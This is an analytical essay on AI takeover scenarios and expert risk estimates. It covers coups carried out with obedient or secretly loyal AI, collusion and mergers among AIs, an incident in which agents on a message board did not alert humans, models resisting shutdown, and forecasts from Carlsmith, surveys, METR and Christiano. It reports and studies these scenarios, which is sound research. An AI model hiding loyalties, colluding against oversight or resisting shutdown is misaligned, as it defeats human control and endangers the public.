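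In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that people in these scenarios slide towards disaster without resisting, and that every feedback loop makes matters worse. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask why people wouldn't notice and organize, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape laws and opinion. But that is only a reason to think resistance might fail. People who lose their jobs while they can still vote will probably resist, and the outcome could depend on whether they do so before or after governments stop needing them.

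Jedlička also adds another meaning of "singularity". A "social singularity" is a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect superintelligence, and it could happen even if nobody ever built one. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, a government that believed a rival was about to gain control of the world might start a war over an AI that would never have worked.

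### People who take power with obedient AI

These three scenarios are about what AIs or markets might do. A small group of people could also take power in an AI-enabled coup, using AIs that did exactly what the group told them to.

People who plan a coup today need soldiers to follow their orders and officials to keep working, and any of them can refuse or talk. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 1 percent chance of giving it away. A plot with a thousand members will almost certainly leak, but one with twelve members and an army of loyal machines has about an 11 percent chance of leaking. Kulveit and colleagues note that even totalitarian governments need people to staff their security forces and have to avoid antagonizing them too much. AI could free a ruler from that limit.

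Civilians could also plot a takeover. A president could replace officials and soldiers with AIs that obeyed only the president. The head of an AI company could keep the best model for private use and give everyone else a weaker one. An engineer could secretly train an AI to be loyal to one person, and the army might later buy it and put it in charge of drones. The third plan would be the hardest to detect, because the AI would pass every ordinary inspection until that person gave it an order.

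Better alignment doesn't prevent people from using AI to take control, and it could help them. A company that learned to make AI perfectly obedient would have solved the problem of misaligned AI, but its AI would also follow orders to carry out a coup. Drexler expected what AI systems would choose to do to be a fairly manageable problem, and thought this made it more important to ask what people would choose to do with them.

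After a successful coup, a few people would hold control. Even if they ruled the whole world as a singleton, this would not be a singularity under the takeover definition, because the AI would remain a tool.

People who used AI to seize power might later lose it to the AI. They would have to trust their AIs with the army, and they could hardly ask the public to help monitor those AIs. If the AIs were misaligned, the coup would have removed most of the people who could have stopped them. If an AI conquered a country and then handed it to its owners, that would be fairly good evidence that it was obedient, though an AI waiting for a chance to gain more power might do the same.

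### Would power stay divided?

If several superintelligent AIs existed and one tried to take over, it would have to beat the others combined. In strategy games, players who are behind tend to gang up on the leader in the same way. The number of rivals needed to outweigh the leader depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and the rivals' capabilities simply add up. If capability doubles every six months, two rivals are enough. If it doubles every month, it takes nine, and if it doubles every week, it takes more than 8,000, which is far more than the number of AI companies.

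A balance of power between AIs would protect people only if some of the AIs cared about people. In 1884 and 1885, European governments met in Berlin, without inviting any Africans, and agreed on rules for claiming African territory. The agreement helped keep the peace among those governments.

Drexler thinks such collusion between AIs would be fragile and easy for people to disrupt. Collusion is easiest when the parties are few and similar, deal with each other repeatedly, and can succeed even if some of them drop out. He would therefore use many different AIs, have some propose answers and others look for faults, and give them no memory of earlier rounds. Any one critic could then expose a deception.

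The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a discouraging test of this idea, although nobody had arranged the agents as Drexler recommends. None of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board alerted a human. If each had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, independently of the others, there was about a 70 percent chance that at least one would. Having many agents was not enough, but these were nearly all copies of one model and had no reason to inform on one another. An AI from another company, assigned to find cheating, might have behaved differently.

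AIs might also merge by agreement. The first comment on *What failure looks like* suggests that AIs could combine their goals and become clones of each other, and so avoid the arguments and office politics that slow down large human organizations. Two AIs with 60 and 40 percent of the power might build a successor that weighted their goals in the same proportion. The rival superpowers' AIs do something similar in *AI 2027*. The commenter adds that even if some countries forbade such mergers, another might let one AI run its whole economy to get ahead. That AI might eventually turn against everyone.

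Before merging, each AI would have reason to check that the successor had the agreed goals. Nobody can yet reliably read a model's goals from its internal settings, so an AI that gave up its independence today would be taking a large risk. A superintelligence might find a way to read those goals reliably. The merged AI could then be a singleton, but it would not be the first superintelligence. The takeover definition would fit only if the merged AI somehow counted as a continuation of the first.

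Competition could wear away human influence even without a war or a merger. Suppose two AIs start out equal. One doubles its resources every year, while the other spends part of its income on people's welfare and so grows by only 90 percent a year. After twenty years the selfish AI is nearly three times as rich as the generous one, and after a hundred years it is about 170 times as rich. A law that taxed both AIs equally for people's benefit would remove the disadvantage, if somebody could still enforce it.

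Governments may also destabilize a divided world before superintelligence arrives. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either race to build it or pause, and they find that racing is most tempting when the two are nearly level. A simplified version shows why. Let a safe win be worth 1 and a safe loss 0, and let racing carry a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that costs each state C. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning later, which is worth 0.5. If one breaks the pause and is then sure to reach superintelligence first, it can expect

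0.85 − 0.15C

This is more than 0.5 whenever C is below about 2.3. A state would therefore keep to the pause only if it thought losing control of AI would be more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning would be good. Even then, it would need to trust the other state, because in this version each state does better by racing if the other races. Roussel and colleagues are still optimistic, because they find that a pause can serve each state's own interests and they think losing control is increasingly seen as more harmful. A close race makes it hard for one AI to dominate, but it may also give governments their best reason to cut corners on safety.

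### How many AIs are there?

It may be impossible to say whether one AI or several took over without first deciding how to count them. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a story set in 2030. A homeowner lets Claude speed up a slow internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' AIs. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the house because it has been using a defence contractor's network. Nobody can work out which AI was responsible, or whether the Claudes were one agent or eighteen.

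Arbel and colleagues propose counting AIs by their goals, and illustrate this with twins named Anna and Betty. Anna always gets the blame when Betty misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna won't change Betty's behaviour, so the law has to treat them as two people. But if each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes while Betty carries on, and the law can deter them only by treating them as one person.

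An AI could be the trained model, one running copy of it, or a single conversation. If every copy of a model has the same goals, the AI loses nothing when one conversation ends, because the other copies will carry on. If each conversation has its own goal, an AI might resist when a user tries to close the window. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models (the numbers that training produces), partly because models have tried to avoid shutdown. Arbel and colleagues point out that this won't help if the weights aren't what has the goals.

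The same two copies of a model could count as two agents for one purpose and as one for another. Suppose a buyer and a seller each use a copy to negotiate the price of a house. One copy aims for a low price and the other for a high one, so they are opponents. If both also aim to keep their model in use, they are on the same side whenever somebody proposes to retire it. The Hugging Face agents were also a mixed case, since some gave up their own chances to help the others, as the second pair of twins might.

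Arbel and colleagues propose "A-corps", companies that people own and AIs run, to make AIs easier to count. The AIs would hold their money and computing power through these companies. An AI manager that shared control with an AI with different goals might lose everything, so managers would choose their partners carefully, and badly run companies would go bankrupt. Over time, each company should come to act like a single agent that a court could fine. The scheme might work well while courts are stronger than the companies. But it would also reward the AIs that were best at acquiring and guarding resources, and an AI with enough resources could ignore a court's fines.

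Counting AIs by their goals can change whether a takeover fits the first-AI definition. In *AI 2027*, one company runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4. If the copies all wanted the same thing and took over, they would count as one AI, and the definition would fit. If each copy mainly wanted success for itself, the same events would leave 300,000 AIs to divide the world among themselves, and some of them might be willing to bargain with people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines AI systems spreading into thousands of niches over billions of instances. If nearly all of them were copies of three or four models, and the copies of each model shared its goals, there would be only three or four AIs, even though the systems might seem too varied for any one AI to control.

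## How likely do informed people think it is?

Informed people rarely, if ever, estimate the probability that the first superintelligent AI will take over by itself. They estimate related things, such as when AI will surpass people, how likely any AI or group of AIs is to take over, or how likely AI is to cause human extinction. These estimates are easy to confuse, because "a 10 percent risk from AI" could refer to extinction or to a takeover that everyone survives.

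### Six conditions multiplied together

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) broke one of these questions into six conditions that would all have to hold by 2070. He gave each condition a probability assuming the earlier ones held, so he could multiply the probabilities.

| Condition | Chance if the earlier ones hold | Chance of all so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
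| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these AIs seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power to them | 40% | 5.4% |
| This destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

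The fifth row gives Carlsmith's probability of an AI takeover, and the sixth adds the condition that the takeover would be a catastrophe. His overall estimate was about 5 percent, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent. Both figures predate ChatGPT. Someone who thinks the first two conditions already hold in late 2026 and keeps Carlsmith's other four numbers would get about 10 percent.

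The multiplication looks more exact than it is. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each condition, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. People also hesitate to call any single condition nearly certain, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the final probability. Carlsmith tried a version with three steps and again got about 5 percent, but by then he was used to thinking in six. He also warned that his total was a lower bound for catastrophes of this kind, because an AI could take power without all six conditions being true. For example, somebody without a strong incentive might still build a dangerous AI out of curiosity.

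Carlsmith counted power-seeking "in aggregate", so his 5.4 percent estimate covers a takeover by one AI or by thousands. A first-AI takeover also requires that the first superintelligent AI take over alone. Its probability would be about 1.4 percent if one takeover in four happened that way, and 5.4 percent if all of them did. Every takeover by the first AI is also an AI takeover, so nobody's estimate of a first-AI takeover in a given period should be higher than their estimate of AI takeover in general.

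This extra condition is more likely to hold if the intelligence explosion is very sudden, and less likely if developers are in a close race. Each detail in a story such as the one about Sable could turn out differently, so the story is less likely than the bare claim that AI will somehow take over, even though its plot can make it feel more believable.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In a survey published in 2017, researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences read an argument for an intelligence explosion. According to the argument, if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in less than five years. About half gave the argument at least an even chance of being broadly correct: 12 percent thought this "quite likely", 17 percent "likely" and 21 percent "about even". Another 24 percent thought it "unlikely"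 and 26 percent "quite unlikely".

Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked the same question in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the median answer of 299 researchers was still close to an even chance. They also asked how soon AI would become vastly better than people after first outperforming them at every task. The median researcher gave a 10 percent chance that this would happen within two years and a 60 percent chance within thirty. Many researchers therefore took the explosion argument seriously but did not expect the sudden jump that would most help a first AI get far ahead of others.

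In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. They asked three groups differently worded questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One group of 1,321 gave a median probability of 5 percent and an average of 16 percent that future AI advances would cause this. A second group of 655 gave a median of 5 percent that AI would cause it within the next hundred years. A third group of 661 gave a median of 10 percent and an average of 19 percent that it would happen because humans could not control advanced AI.

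Those answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a disaster. Terrorists might use an obedient AI to design a virus, for instance. The narrower question should have received the lower number, but it received the higher one, as it had in 2022. Chance alone would produce a gap in the averages as large as 2023's in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. Mentioning a loss of control probably made the risk seem greater by bringing a particular story to mind.

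None of these questions was about a single AI, and all of them counted extinction and disempowerment together. Grace and colleagues also asked about something closer to the motive for a takeover. They asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median answer below 50%.

### Forecasts of when

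The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of an April and May 2026 poll of a panel including AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). They considered an AI that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

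These dates are for very capable AI, which need not be superintelligent. An AI that matched a lawyer at the 90th percentile, for example, would not be superhuman. The experts also gave an 11 percent chance that by 2040 AI would matter as much as the rise of humans, the top level of a ten-level scale. That doesn't mean they feared a takeover, and 57.5 percent of them expected AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive.

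The AI Futures Project gave much earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think AI that can replace a company's entire team of human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only an even chance that AI able to replace such a team would arrive before 2029.

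The group used several methods to make its new forecasts. Extending the recent trend in how well AI judges which research is worth doing gave a date between July and September 2027. Extending people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave the middle of 2028. The group's main model, fitted to METR's new estimates, gave February 2027. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed influenced the group most, so its dates could move again if METR revised that estimate. Before the update, even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

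Forecasters have recently both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) shows that both moved their AGI forecasts later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took three.

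### Warnings and doubts in late 2026

Christiano gave the most alarming of the recent estimates. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him opening the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant a situation in which AI systems with their own goals "call the shots" as humans do today, and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the American military. His definition refers to systems in the plural and doesn't require everyone to die, though he thought it reasonably likely that many people would. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

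A week later Christiano told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. The 10 percent is compatible with his coin flip over three years, which would be about 21 percent a year if the risk were the same each year. Christiano thinks much of the risk comes later, and the coin flip assumes full speed, whereas the 10 percent allows for some precautions. He said the one-year risk would be significantly higher without them.

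Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, not for the OpenAI Foundation, whose board he had just joined. Christiano said his view had changed partly because of the hundreds of mathematical results AI had produced within about a month and METR's finding about the speed of research.

Christiano also told his Toronto audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die. The subheading of Wells's article turns this into "AI will probably kill most of us", which is a stronger claim, because the most likely cause of death may still account for a minority of deaths. Heart disease, for example, is the most common cause of death in the United States but accounts for about a fifth of deaths.

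Some assessments of present models put the risk much lower. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models were very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment across many situations. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

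Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but made no redactions. METR had access to much more private data for a companion review in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

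METR's reviews don't contradict Christiano, who was mostly worried about models that don't exist yet. If models are safe mainly because they are weak, they will lose that protection as they get stronger.

Even if much stronger models arrive soon, governments and armies may be slow to give an AI the power it would need to take over. This is a strong objection to scenarios in which people give control away within a year or two. It is weaker for AI companies, which can start using a new model the day they finish it.

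The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, considers it irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone. He accepts that some systems can improve parts of themselves, but compares this to trying to make a living cell from ordinary chemicals. After seventy years, chemists can make many of the components but can't get them to sustain one another. He also asks what score anyone could have trained an AI to maximize to make it discover calculus.

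The comparison with cells is unconvincing because AI companies, unlike chemists working from lifeless ingredients, begin with systems that already do much of their programming. His question about calculus is harder to answer, and it fits Epoch AI's finding that models were poor at inventing new training techniques. But an AI might not need an idea as original as calculus to take over, especially if people had already put it in charge of important systems.

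### Why the numbers differ so much

The table lists the main estimates and what each of them is about. None concerns a takeover by the first AI acting alone.

| Source | Estimate | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021–22 | About 5%, then over 10%, by 2070 | Catastrophe from any AI takeover |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording | Extinction or severe disempowerment |
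| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Median of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 | Arrival of AI better than most professionals |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Low, for the models of July 2026 | Catastrophic harm from misaligned AI |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028, without a major slowdown | Arrival of AI better than top experts |
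| Christiano, November 2026 | About 10% in one year; about 50% in three years at full speed | Any AI takeover |

Even people answering the same question can reach very different estimates, because small disagreements multiply. Suppose a takeover requires five conditions. Someone who gives each a 40 percent chance would put the chance of a takeover at about 1 percent, while someone who gives each an 80 percent chance would put it at about 33 percent.

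Wording can have an even larger effect. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues describe a study in which Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about the danger that AI poses to humanity's survival. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events.

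The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 date could also be later than the AI's actual arrival, because it depends on when most of the institute's panel will agree that the AI exists. A reader's comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, describes an error involving an earlier question that also asked what other people would think. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out the error.

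People who answer these surveys may also differ from those who don't. In 2012–13, Bostrom and Müller polled the hundred most-cited AI researchers. Their letter, included in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), warned that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only if nearly everybody replied, and urged even those who thought the poll "futile or misguided" to take part. Only 15 percent of the people Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 took their survey. If 30 percent of all researchers were worried about AI, and the worried ones were twice as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up 46 percent of the respondents.

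The bias could also go the other way, if worried researchers were too busy to answer surveys. In the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the researchers who replied had less influential publication records than those who didn't, and were more likely to work at universities. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about the risks of AI tended to give higher estimates. The arguments may have persuaded them, or they may have studied the arguments because they were already worried.

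Individual forecasters aren't a random sample either. Carlsmith wrote that the people he talked to most about the subject were "heavily selected for being concerned" about it. Christiano, Karnofsky, Soares and Yudkowsky all gave him comments on his report. Nikola Jurkovic, one of METR's three reviewers in October, has also been a researcher at the AI Futures Project. That project and Christiano both cite METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. Several alarming forecasts from this group are therefore weaker evidence than the same number from people who had never met, though these connections don't make any of the forecasters wrong.

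Finally, there are no past cases from which to calculate a probability. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of millions of houses, but nobody has observed a superintelligence. Hinton has put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within twenty years at 20 percent, but he added that such numbers are "all just gut feelings", according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*.

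Waiting won't quickly show who is right about the risk of a takeover. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk for next year at 10 percent and another puts it at 1 percent, and you consider them equally likely to be right. If the year passes without a takeover, your confidence in the first should fall only from 50 to about 48 percent. Forecasts of when such an AI will arrive are easier to test. If AI companies still need their human researchers at the end of 2027, Lifland and colleagues will have been wrong about the most likely date, but we still won't know whether an AI would take over once it arrived.
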